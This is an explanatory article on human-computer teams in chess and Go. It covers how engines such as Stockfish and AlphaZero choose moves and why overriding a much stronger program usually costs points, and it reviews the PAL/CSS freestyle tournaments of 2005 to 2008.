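# Human control over superhuman chess and Go programs: why it can weaken play, and when human-AI teams do better

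## How game programs came to outplay people, and what human control over one means

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both sides see the whole position and luck plays no part. The best computer programs, which chess players call engines, are now superhuman at both games, meaning they play far better than the best people under normal match conditions. They still make mistakes. People often play alongside a program, and a team in which the person has the final say over each move is called a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth. For some years in the 2000s, centaurs beat both unaided people and unaided programs. With today's programs, a person who can overrule the machine more often loses the team points than gains them. This change is largely due to how the programs choose their moves and how far ahead of people they now are.

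### How a program chooses a move

Each legal move in a position leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Programmers call this branching structure a game tree. The tree grows too quickly for a computer to follow every line to the end of the game, so a program looks some distance ahead, stops, and estimates how good the position it has reached is for one side. This estimate is a number called the evaluation. Chess players usually read it in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn.

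Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, works backwards from those numbers, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White at +0.2. After the second, one reply leaves White at +3 and another leaves White at −2. Black would choose the reply that leads to −2, so White should play the first move. Programmers call this minimax search. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the answer. Once the program has found that the first move secures +0.2 and that some reply to the second leads to −2, it can skip the remaining replies to the second, because they can't raise that move's score above −2.

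*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the rest of the 2016 version of Stockfish worked. The program evaluated a position with a weighted sum of hand-picked features, including material, pawn structure, king safety and mobility. Such a sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so the program first played out any pending captures and checks. It also took shortcuts that are not provably safe. In one, it supposed that a side passed its turn. If that side would still stand well, the program assumed that a real move would do at least as well and stopped looking. This assumption fails in the rare positions where every move does harm, and the program had only simple rules for spotting them. With such shortcuts, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second.

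AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, uses a neural network instead of a handcrafted evaluation. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives two outputs. The policy output assigns each move a probability, which is a first guess at how promising the move is. The value output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Some earlier systems needed a separate network for each output, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

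The two outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves with a high policy probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average values of the moves that led there. It then plays the move it has visited most. AlphaZero examined only 80 thousand chess positions a second, about a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and concentrated on the lines its network rated as promising.

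The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises bad predictions. In the second term, p is the network's policy and π is the move probabilities from the tree search. This term shrinks as the policy comes to resemble the search. The last term keeps the network's adjustable values, θ, from growing too large. The search usually improves on the network's policy, and the network is then trained to match the search, so each round of games starts from a better policy than the last. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

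Before AlphaZero, all strong programs for chess and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, had relied on alpha-beta search with game-specific rules, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaZero's method carried over from game to game, although a network that has learned chess still cannot play Go well. The open-source programs Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and KataGo, which plays Go, follow the same approach. Stockfish has since borrowed from it too, adopting a neural network for evaluation in 2020 and dropping its handcrafted evaluation in 2023, though it keeps its alpha-beta search. Stockfish's developers trained the network in the current version, 19, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored.

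Both designs give a human partner much the same information: a ranking of moves, with an evaluation and an expected continuation for each, but no reasons in words.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. The match did not quite settle whether people or programs were stronger. Programs running on commercially available computers drew three matches against Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and 2003. In November 2005 the former champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions. In late 2006, in the last major match between a person and a chess program, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in Bonn without losing a game.

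For about a decade, the best people and the best programs were close in strength but good at different things. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of recent chess research, describes the division of labour that made a partnership look sensible at the time. The program would calculate and check tactics, while the person supplied strategic judgement and the long-term plan.

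Programs took longer to outplay people at Go than at chess. DeepMind published its program AlphaGo in January 2016, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them, and in December 2017 AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. In a match of 100 chess games against Stockfish, at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

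### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score: the average result of a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating lead over the opponent, the player's expected score E is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 100-point rating lead raises that to 0.64, which was also AlphaZero's average score in those 100 games, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91.

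Magnus Carlsen is the highest-rated person in December 2026, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a volunteer group that tests chess programs, rates Stockfish at about 3650 in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. That lead of about 846 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−846/400)), or about 0.992 points per game. Carlsen could expect about one point, from a single win or two draws, in 130 games.

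That figure is much less exact than it looks. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other programs, and hardly any games connect the two groups. The formula uses only rating differences, so a tester could add 200 points to every rating on a list without changing its predictions. Pohl (2026), who tests engines, anchors his list by setting Stockfish 17.1 at 3854. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because, he says, realistic human numbers no longer exist for programs. *CEGT*, another testing group's list, rates the newer Stockfish 18 at only 3612 (Schüle, 2026). The gap is wider still between two chess variants. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces, and at 3829 in a related variant called Chess324.

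At his rating of 2804, Carlsen could expect to score about one point every 106 games by Schüle's figure, or one every 420 by Pohl's. Nobody disputes that the program is stronger. Stockfish's developers described version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

### What a person in control decides

The fullest form of control is the final say on every move. Kasparov introduced it to top-level play in 1998 as "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer program to check candidate lines for blunders and then plays whatever seems best. He and Veselin Topalov drew the first such match 3–3 in León, Spain, with an hour each per game. Freestyle chess later allowed any help, including several programs and other people. (Organisers now use the same name for an unrelated variant with shuffled pieces.) An override is a move the person plays instead of the one the program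 recommends. When the program is much stronger than the person, an override is far more likely to make the move worse than better. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention under those conditions an "asymmetric error channel".

A person can also run two or more programs and choose between their moves when they disagree. The person then only has to judge which program is more reliable in that kind of position, rather than find a better move than the programs can. Even if the person chooses badly, the move played is still one that a strong program picked.

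Control over the opening is narrower still. The person decides what kind of game it will be by choosing the first moves, typically from a database showing who has played them and with what results. The program then plays the rest of the game.

In some teams, the partners alternate moves without consulting each other, as in pair Go. Neither partner can overrule the other, but the human makes half the team's moves, and the program has to play on from the positions those moves lead to. Researchers can study such teams without recruiting people by using Maia, a chess program trained on human games to predict human moves.

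The last form of control is a veto that the person rarely uses. The program's move stands unless the person objects. Formally, this is the same power as having the final say on every move, since the person could object every time. But a player who objects only once in several games leaves the team almost as strong as the program, even if the objections are bad.

In these arrangements, people make decisions at different levels, and Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the level at which they are useful can shift as programs improve. Someone whose moves no longer help may still contribute by selecting and configuring the programs or by handling exceptions. Whether people do contribute in practice has to be judged from results, and the answer depends on what the team is compared with.

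### Augmentation and synergy

"The team did well" can mean two things, which Ciancarini and Pareschi separate with two subtractions. Write P(H) for the person's performance alone, P(A) for the program's alone, and P(H+A) for the team's. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person:

P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy is its gain over whichever member is better alone:

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A team shows augmentation if the first quantity is positive and synergy if the second is positive. If the second is negative, the team would have scored higher by letting its stronger member play alone. The invented figures below give the average score per game against the same opponents for one person paired with each of two programs.

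| | With a weaker program | With a stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Program alone | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Team | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The person and the team score the same in both columns, so augmentation is 0.15 in each. Synergy is +0.10 with the weaker program and −0.25 with the stronger one, and this difference is visible only from the programs' solo scores in the middle row. The person's solo score is just as necessary. If the person in the left-hand column had scored 0.60 alone, the team would still have beaten the program, but the person would have done better without it.

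Real contests often lack one of the three scores needed to test synergy. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish 5 with help from an older version of the program Rybka, and lost by 1½ to ½. The loss is poor evidence against centaurs, because a test of synergy would also need the scores of Rybka alone and Nakamura alone against Stockfish. Two games are also far too few.

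Ciancarini and Pareschi cite an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. A program playing alone has no score to compare with what a person learns, so such a result can show augmentation (people do better with AI than without it) but not synergy (the two together do better than the better of them alone). Outside chess, a meta-analysis they cite found augmentation on average, but not synergy. Direct tests are still scarce in chess. Of the 84 studies from 2023 to 2026 at the core of their review, only seven evaluated how well people and programs complement each other, and the review's coding did not separate augmentation from synergy.

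## Why overruling a stronger program usually costs points

Suppose a person overrides a program n times in a game. Let q be the probability that an override is better than the program's move. When it is better, the team's expected score rises by g, and when it is worse, the score falls by l. One override then changes the expected score by qg − (1 − q)l on average, and all of them together change it by

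n[qg − (1 − q)l]

The person breaks even when qg = (1 − q)l, which gives

q = l/(g + l)

If a good override gains as many points as a bad one loses, the person has to be right half the time to break even, and more often if bad overrides lose more.

In an invented example, a program plays an equally strong opponent, so its expected score is 0.50. Its human partner overrides it five times and is right one time in five. A good override raises the expected score by 0.02, and a bad one lowers it by 0.05. Each override changes the score by 0.2 × 0.02 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.036 on average, so five lower it by 0.18, to 0.32. The Elo formula D = 400 log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), where E is the expected score, converts this to a loss of about 130 Elo points. To break even, the person would have to be right 0.05/0.07 of the time, or about 71%. The table shows results under other assumptions, still with five overrides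 and a starting score of 0.50.

| Probability of being right (q) | Gain when right (g) | Loss when wrong (l) | Team's score | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −131 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.42 | −56 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.425 | −53 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.53 | +21 |

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) provides some evidence on whether these sizes are realistic. It studied the reverse case, in which a stronger program overrules a weaker one. Two equally weakened copies of Stockfish played each other, and a full-strength copy replaced a few of White's moves. White scored 0.51 without help and 0.585 with five replacements at random moments, a gain of 0.015 per replacement. If replacing a weak program's move with a superhuman one gains so little, 0.02 is a generous guess for the gain when a person improves on a superhuman program's move.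 The comparison is rough, because at many of those random moments the weakened and full-strength copies would have played the same move.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of the size of the loss. In its games, a coin toss before each move decided whether Leela or a weak version of Maia would play it. Leela gave away an average of 1.16 percentage points of winning chances per move and Maia 4.21, a difference of about 0.03 of a point. These averages include moves on which the two would have agreed, so the loss from a real disagreement is larger. But this Maia imitates players who are weaker than about four-fifths of those on Lichess. A loss of 0.05 of a point is plausible for someone of that standard but probably too high for a grandmaster, for whom the table's second row may be closer.

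### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the effects of overrides add up, but they can't do so for long, since 14 overrides at −0.036 each would take the team's score below zero. How much a mistake matters depends on the position. According to their FAQ, Stockfish's developers now scale the program's evaluation so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. A small mistake at 0.0 usually still leads to a draw, while the same mistake at −1.0 can easily lose the game.

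Timing also matters. When Keren let the strong copy choose when to replace a move, a single replacement raised White's score to 0.656, more than five random ones had. The strong copy intervened only if its move would improve the expected score by about 0.2 or more. Two, three and four replacements brought the score to 0.762, 0.838 and 0.907, so each added less than the one before. The values of g and l therefore average over very unequal cases, from overrides in quiet positions, most of which change almost nothing, to overrides at critical moments, which can decide the game.

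The formula also treats overrides as independent, although one bad move often leads to another. After an override, the person may understand the new position less well, or may override the program again to defend their idea. Mistakes also do less damage against a person than against another program. Keren found that people score about 0.08 less than engines do from equally promising positions, because they fail to convert some winning positions.

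### Why the person is usually wrong when the two disagree

A player can choose well and still have a q of only 0.2. Suppose a position offers two moves, one better than the other. The person finds the better one 60% of the time and the program 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The person is right and the program wrong in 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of positions. The program is right and the person wrong in 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. The person can overrule the program only in the 41% of positions where they disagree, and is right in 3 out of 41 of those, or about 7%. Someone who found the better move 80% of the time would still be right in only 17% of disagreements.

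By the same arithmetic, to reach the break-even figure of 71% against this program, the person would have to find the better move about 98% of the time, which is more often than the program does. So overriding helps only in the kinds of position where the person is the better judge. A program can be much stronger overall and still judge some positions worse than a person does. Go players have found positions that superhuman programs misjudge badly. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used simulated teams of Maia and Leela to measure how much a partner could gain from such positions in chess.

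A person who overrules a program is more likely to be right when the program is no stronger than they are. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared more than 100,000 moves from tournament games between players rated at least 2500 with the choices of a version of Stockfish 8 weakened to about 2700. They used a much stronger version as the judge. In 60% of cases the person's move and the weakened program's were equally good. In the rest, the person's move was sometimes worse and sometimes better. A grandmaster who overruled a program of that strength would often have been right. The gap in strength lowers q, and that gap is now more than 800 Elo points even for the world's highest-rated player.

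People find it hard to tell when overruling the program would help. The program displays one continuation, but it chose its move after examining and rejecting a huge number of others, and a person can check only a few of them. The reason for a move may also become clear only several moves later.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas, describes a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could drive it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The apparently wasted move matters in one critical line, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop four moves later. The sacrifice works only because Black's pawn has moved and left the king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be lost. After seeing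 the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". In another position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural".

Before any teaching, the four players chose AlphaZero's move in 0, 25, 33 and 38% of the positions they saw. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was slightly lower. The figures show how often some of the best players in the world would have preferred another move. They don't estimate q, because the researchers picked positions that illustrated ideas more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and counted any other move as a miss without testing whether it was worse. Even after studying AlphaZero's analysis, the players matched its choice in only 42 to 58% of new positions. In their comments, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

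### Costs that come with control

Human control can weaken a team even if every override is sound. If it lowers the team's expected score by c in ways other than bad overrides, the full change is n[qg − (1 − q)l] − c.

Part of c comes from the clock time a person uses. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports matches between versions 17 and 14 from ordinary openings. With one minute each per game, plus 0.6 seconds a move, version 17 led by 72 Elo points. When version 14 got four times as long, the lead shrank to 19, so each doubling of thinking time added about 26 points. A person who used half the program's time at that speed would lose the team about as many points as one average override in the first worked example. In games of ten seconds a side, a doubling added nearly twice as much, which suggests that the loss shrinks as games get slower. The program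 can keep searching while the person thinks, but the team then has less time for later moves.

A person who wants to compare moves usually has the program display more than one. Stockfish then has to work out exact evaluations for moves it would otherwise dismiss quickly. In one-minute games, showing two lines lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 97 Elo points, and showing five lowered it by 235. The lost time explains the drop, since two lines gave slightly better play than one when the testers let each setting search to the same depth, however long it took. The testers also started the one-minute games from lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws and so larger Elo differences, so the drop in an ordinary game would be smaller.

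Showing several lines hardly weakens programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, because they already collect values for the alternatives while looking for the best move. The engine tester pohl4711 (2021, *SPCC*) ran Komodo Dragon in its Monte Carlo tree search mode with five different numbers of lines and found all five versions within 11 Elo points of one another. A person who wants to see the alternatives therefore gives up less playing strength with Leela, which uses this kind of search, than with Stockfish.

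Trying out an idea on the same computer also weakens play, because the program stops working on the actual position. Stockfish keeps earlier results in memory so it doesn't have to start again, but positions from the side investigation can overwrite them. The loss from overwriting is probably small. In games of four minutes a side, cutting the memory from 256 megabytes to 64 made no measurable difference, and the loss reached 95 Elo points only when memory was cut to 1 megabyte. Losing processor time has a steadier effect, with each 1% of speed worth about 1.4 Elo points in one-minute games.

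People can also make operating mistakes, such as entering the wrong move, setting up the wrong position or letting the clock run out. These mistakes don't involve chess judgement, so even a grandmaster can make them. The freestyle tournaments of 2014 and 2017 provide measurements of such errors.

Switching between two decision-makers can also disrupt a plan. Hamade and colleagues note that players often adopt a move an engine recommends and then find they can't follow it up. In AlphaZero's bishop line, someone who accepted the first moves and then refused to give up the queen would lose the benefit of the plan. A centaur can avoid this if the person consults the program again on the next move instead of switching to their own judgement.

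Some people try to prevent this by playing only moves they understand, but that restricts the program too. Hamade and colleagues built chess programs to leave a weak partner in positions it could handle. In ordinary games against Leela, these programs scored 14% at best. In the coin-toss games, with a weak Maia as partner on each side, the most successful of them scored 66.5% against Leela's team. It gave away more per move than Leela did (1.37 points against 1.16), but its partner gave away much less than Leela's (3.37 against 4.21). Nakamura has said that he does something similar in hand-and-brain chess, where one partner names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. When he names the piece for a weaker player, he often picks a less than ideal move that suits the partner better. Choosing moves that the weaker partner can follow is sensible if that partner has to take over.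 In a centaur, the program is available on every move, so the team still weakens its play by choosing understandable moves but benefits much less from them.

### Does a final say cost anything if nobody uses it?

One objection is that giving a person the final say could never hurt the team if they knew their own limits. If they never override, n is zero and the team plays the program's moves. If they override only when they know that q is above l/(g + l), the team does better than the program on average.

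The objection is right that the power to overrule a program does not itself lose points. A team loses points when the person overrules the program badly, delays it by checking its moves, or restricts what it may play. Only the bad overrides disappear when n is zero. Someone who examines every move and always approves it still uses clock time, and may weaken the search by asking for a second line. To avoid these losses too, the person would have to stop checking, and would then miss the rare program errors that make the final say worth having. The best arrangement is probably for the person to look closely only at kinds of position where they already know the program to be unreliable.

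It also takes unusual restraint to have the power to overrule a program and rarely use it. Grandmasters have failed badly in freestyle tournaments because their confidence led them to interfere too often, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer*. Studies outside chess show a similar pattern. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that many participants chose to use a pricing algorithm and then often departed from its recommendations. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people shown the judgements of a 90% accurate lie-detection model were right only 76% of the time.

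A sound policy for people who can't tell good advice from bad is to accept nearly all of it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separately models how well a person spots errors and how readily they accept advice in general. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the result. In the model, this held even for people who were poor at spotting errors, because they gained more from the additional good advice than they lost from the additional mistakes. In the override formula, this corresponds to lowering n when a person can't raise q.

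*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants and acts on it can always do better than one that follows the person's literal orders. This result depends on the robot understanding the person's aims, and the paper also studies how performance suffers when it doesn't. In chess this is rarely a problem, because both partners normally want the best result and an order to play a weaker move gives the program no new information about the goal. But a player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may reasonably refuse a risky winning attempt, even though that override could lower the expected score of the game.

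### Why there is more to lose than to gain

A correct override can gain at most what the program's move gave away. As programs improve, they give away less, so g shrinks. The loss from a bad override has no such limit, since one blunder can throw away a drawn or winning game however well the program had played. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the error channel asymmetric because of this imbalance.

Measurements of Stockfish show that later versions have less room for improvement. *Useful data* reports how much each version gained from endgame tablebases, files that give the correct result of every position with up to six pieces on the board. In fast games, tablebases added between 14 and 17 Elo points to versions 6 to 11, but less than 3 points to version 15. Extra thinking time also helps less than it did. In games of five seconds a side, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points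 to version 7 and about 25 to version 15. If perfect information about endgames adds so little, a person who is right only some of the time can add very little there.

Frequent draws further limit the possible gain. According to the Stockfish FAQ, top programs of similar strength draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially in slower games and on powerful hardware. Its example of a convincing win is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, in which the winner averages only 0.585 points a game. Human help that produced this result would have added 0.085 points a game to an even score, while a single blunder that loses a drawn position gives up 0.5 points.

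Hamade and colleagues found that the quality of the weak partner's moves mattered more the closer its team was to winning, because a weak player can lose a won game but can do little to rescue a lost one. Strong players also tend to become less accurate when they are ahead. In the games that Strittmatter and colleagues studied, players who were ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 percentage points more likely than players in level positions to choose a worse move than the weakened program, and no more likely to choose a better one. The researchers suggest that players who are ahead may prefer safer or simpler moves. With each extra hour on the clock, moves better than the program's became 3.9 percentage points more likely and worse ones 2.5 points less likely.

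None of this applies when the program rates two moves as equally good. Then g and l are both close to zero, and the person risks little by choosing either move. They might prefer the one that leads to a familiar kind of position, or the one that this particular opponent will find harder to answer. Some risk remains because the evaluations are only estimates. Stockfish also needs extra search time to evaluate a second move, though this hardly matters when players have days for each move.

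## Freestyle chess, 2005 to 2008: when human-program teams beat programs

Kasparov and Topalov both used the program Fritz 5 when they drew their 1998 match at León 3–3. No program played alone, so the result can't show whether either man with Fritz played better than Fritz would have played by itself. The León events of the next four years had the same limitation, because they too set one grandmaster with a program against another.

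Centaurs (human-program teams) and unattended programs competed in the same eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The tournaments were called PAL/CSS after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and their organiser, the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. They were played on Playchess, the chess server of the German company ChessBase.

### Two amateurs and three home computers

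ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the 2005 rules, which allowed any outside help. Entrants could consult programs, books, clubmates or grandmasters, or let a program play by itself. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Eleven of the 48 entrants in a qualifier advanced to an eight-round main tournament, where titled players and the strongest computer teams joined them. The top eight then played four-game knockout matches for a first prize of $10,000.

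The favourite was Hydra, a computer with purpose-built chess chips, which the PAL Group itself was developing. Its team entered two versions, and neither reached the last eight. One had 16 processors, played every game without human intervention and scored 3½ out of 8. The other had 32 processors and some human intervention, and scored 4. The extra half point is not evidence that the people helped, because the extra processors should have made the second machine stronger anyway. However, that machine was also running software that the team had installed two days before the event and had not fully tested.

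An entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, finishing a full point ahead of the field both times. The team was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose US Chess Federation ratings of 1685 and 1381 were ordinary for club players. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Many spectators suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied it, and Cramton and Stephen said that nobody had helped them.

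Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and relied mainly on two programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. In each position they shortlisted moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on agreement between the programs. They then split the lines between them. When one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. Stephen had already run programs in more than 10,000 games on Playchess, so they knew how each tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. They also tried to see past a program's horizon, the point where it stops looking ahead.

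All this took time. In one quarter-final game they had to move before they could reach a clear conclusion about a pawn advance. They made a mistake soon afterwards and nearly lost.

The third game of the final, with the score at 1–1, shows how the two ZackS players treated the programs' advice. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games between programs, and on move 16 he played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. After 22 moves White was a pawn ahead, with the queen on h6, close to Black's king. Almost every program recommended a quiet pawn move, h3. The two considered it for some time, but moved the queen back to e3. They thought Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and with White's queen on e3 he would first have to move his own queen to a worse square. Dobrov moved his queen to c7, and ZackS played h3 on the next move.

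This override only delayed the programs' move by one turn, so it probably risked little. It is unknown whether it gained anything. Four moves later, ZackS and a program disagreed about more than move order. Fritz 8 rated Black's position as slightly better, but ZackS kept to their plan. By move 34, almost any program would have shown a forced win for White. Fritz may have misjudged the position, or Dobrov may have made a mistake before then.

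Two amateurs won the tournament a week after ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) called a grandmaster with a computer the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet. The organisers had drawn that conclusion from the quarter-finals, where six of the eight teams were titled players with computers.

The only unattended program in the last eight, Dieb Fritz, ran on a four-processor server and lost to Vladimir Kosyrev, a grandmaster with a weaker machine. In one game it fixed its central pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its own bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces down to an endgame that Dieb Fritz lost because of that bishop. He had offered a draw one move after the pawns became stuck, so he probably had not foreseen a win then, although the game's annotator suggested that only a person could have planned this so far ahead.

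ZackS never repeated this success. In the second tournament, the team missed the final and let Shredder play the team's last game unattended, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*. In the fourth, the entry named ZackS came last of 76, but a second entry from the same team reached the final and shared third place.

### Who chose the second champion's moves?

Later accounts often credit centaurs with all eight titles. The second title is the doubtful one.

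That tournament, in March and April 2006, allowed only 45 minutes per game plus five seconds a move. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part in the series, reported on it in *Freestyle tournament* (2006). He describes how Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, left the program Rybka to play by itself on one ordinary PC and won the qualifier with 7½ out of 8. Nobody else scored more than 6. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the eight-team final. Playing four consecutive games in a day could mean eight hours of analysis without a break. During the event, 25 entrants switched between centaur play and unattended play, some to escape the strain and others because their program was doing badly.

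Zor_Champ won the final of a Freestyle tournament. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that the team ran Hydra. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, came second with his program's help, and an unattended copy of Rybka came third. The organisers planned to return to a time control of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds so that people could "play a more constructive role".

Descriptions of Zor_Champ changed during 2006. In 2005 the name had referred to the Hydra machine playing without human intervention. In March 2006 ChessBase listed Hydra among the programs that had qualified and gave Zor_Champ as its nickname, and just before the final Nickel also grouped it with the engines. In May, Nickel wrote in ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006) that Zor_Champ had "played as a centaur", but he wrote only that "we must assume" its operator coordinated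 several programs and used them critically. In October, Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reported rumours that the operator used Hydra "in centaur style" and said that no details were available.

So a person was probably involved, and the operator was well known for his skill in computer chess and his self-written opening books. He most likely chose the openings and decided between programs when they disagreed. None of these reports describes him playing a move against the advice of all his programs. If he had the final say, the title counts as a win for a human-program team, but it isn't evidence that human moves improved on Hydra's.

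Rybka allows a closer comparison because some entrants ran it unattended and others used it with people. In the qualifier, Varkey's unattended copy finished a point and a half ahead of Rajlich's team, which included two International Masters (the title below grandmaster) and a grandmaster. In the final, Rajlich's team finished ahead of all three unattended copies. The entrants had different computers, so even this comparison doesn't isolate what the people added.

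### The later tournaments

Unattended programs were a large part of the field in most of the tournaments. The table shows how many entered the first six tournaments and how many reached the final stage. The figures come from Nickel's reports, except the estimate in the fourth row, which is by Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who competed as Flying Saucers.

| Tournament | Entries without a person | Unattended programs in the final stage | Winner |
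|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | no figure | 1 of 8 | ZackS |
| Second, 2006 | 24 of 146 | 3 of 8, or 4 with Zor_Champ | Zor_Champ |
| Third, 2006 | about 30 of more than 100 | 0 of 8 | Rajlich |
| Fourth, 2006 | 30 to 50% | 2 of 10 | Xakru |
| Fifth, 2007 | no figure | 0 of 10 | Flying Saucers |
| Sixth, 2007 | about half of 112 | 4 of 10 | Rajlich |

The third tournament restored the longer time control, and no unattended program reached the final. About two would have if the finalists had matched the mix of entrants. This result fits the organisers' idea that people needed more time. But three unattended copies of Rybka reached the tie-breaks, and Nickel (2006), in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, thought a different outcome had been equally possible.

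Rajlich's team won the final with 5 out of 7 and no losses. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, attributed the decisive games to "brilliant positional ideas produced by the human players". The same final also showed how human control can weaken play. A strong correspondence player competing as Campolungo turned an equal position into a lost one on move 17 when his mouse slipped. His mouse slipped again three rounds later, and he finished last.

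In the fourth tournament, an unattended copy of Rybka called Nebula won the qualifier. Xakru, a team of two Czech players who had qualified in tenth and last place, won the final. Their method included consistently opposing the programs' advice and creating "fog" and confusion on the board. Nielsen came second. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, described a "clear, but lucky dominance" of centaurs (human-program teams). The scores fit "lucky" better than "clear", since Nebula and another automatic program, Jazzled, shared third place with 5 points each out of 9, while the other eight entrants averaged 4.4. Nebula lost its last game and would have tied for first if it had won.

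Two unattended entries qualified for the fifth final, where both switched to centaur play. One shared third place and the other came last. Nielsen won, half a point ahead of a team led by Anson Williams, a London engineer with no tournament rating.

*Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that by the sixth tournament about half the entrants were leaving their programs to play alone. These entrants took five of the ten places in the final, in line with their share of the field, but one of the five then played the final as a centaur. Mission Control, which ran Rybka on 32 processors, won the qualifier but finished sixth in the final. Rajlich's team won again, and three other centaurs shared second place.

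The label "centaur" fits one of those three only loosely. According to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), Dennis Breder, an International Master, chose the moves in only two of his nine games and drew both. His program played the other seven by itself and scored 4½ points, although one of its two wins came when the opponent ran out of time.

Williams won the seventh tournament, in September 2007, as captain of the team Ibermax, according to ChessBase's *Chess Festival in Benidorm*. Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence player who had taken the tenth and last qualifying place, won the eighth, in April 2008. ChessBase reported that none of the earlier champion teams reached that final, though Cramton did under another name.

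### How good were the moves?

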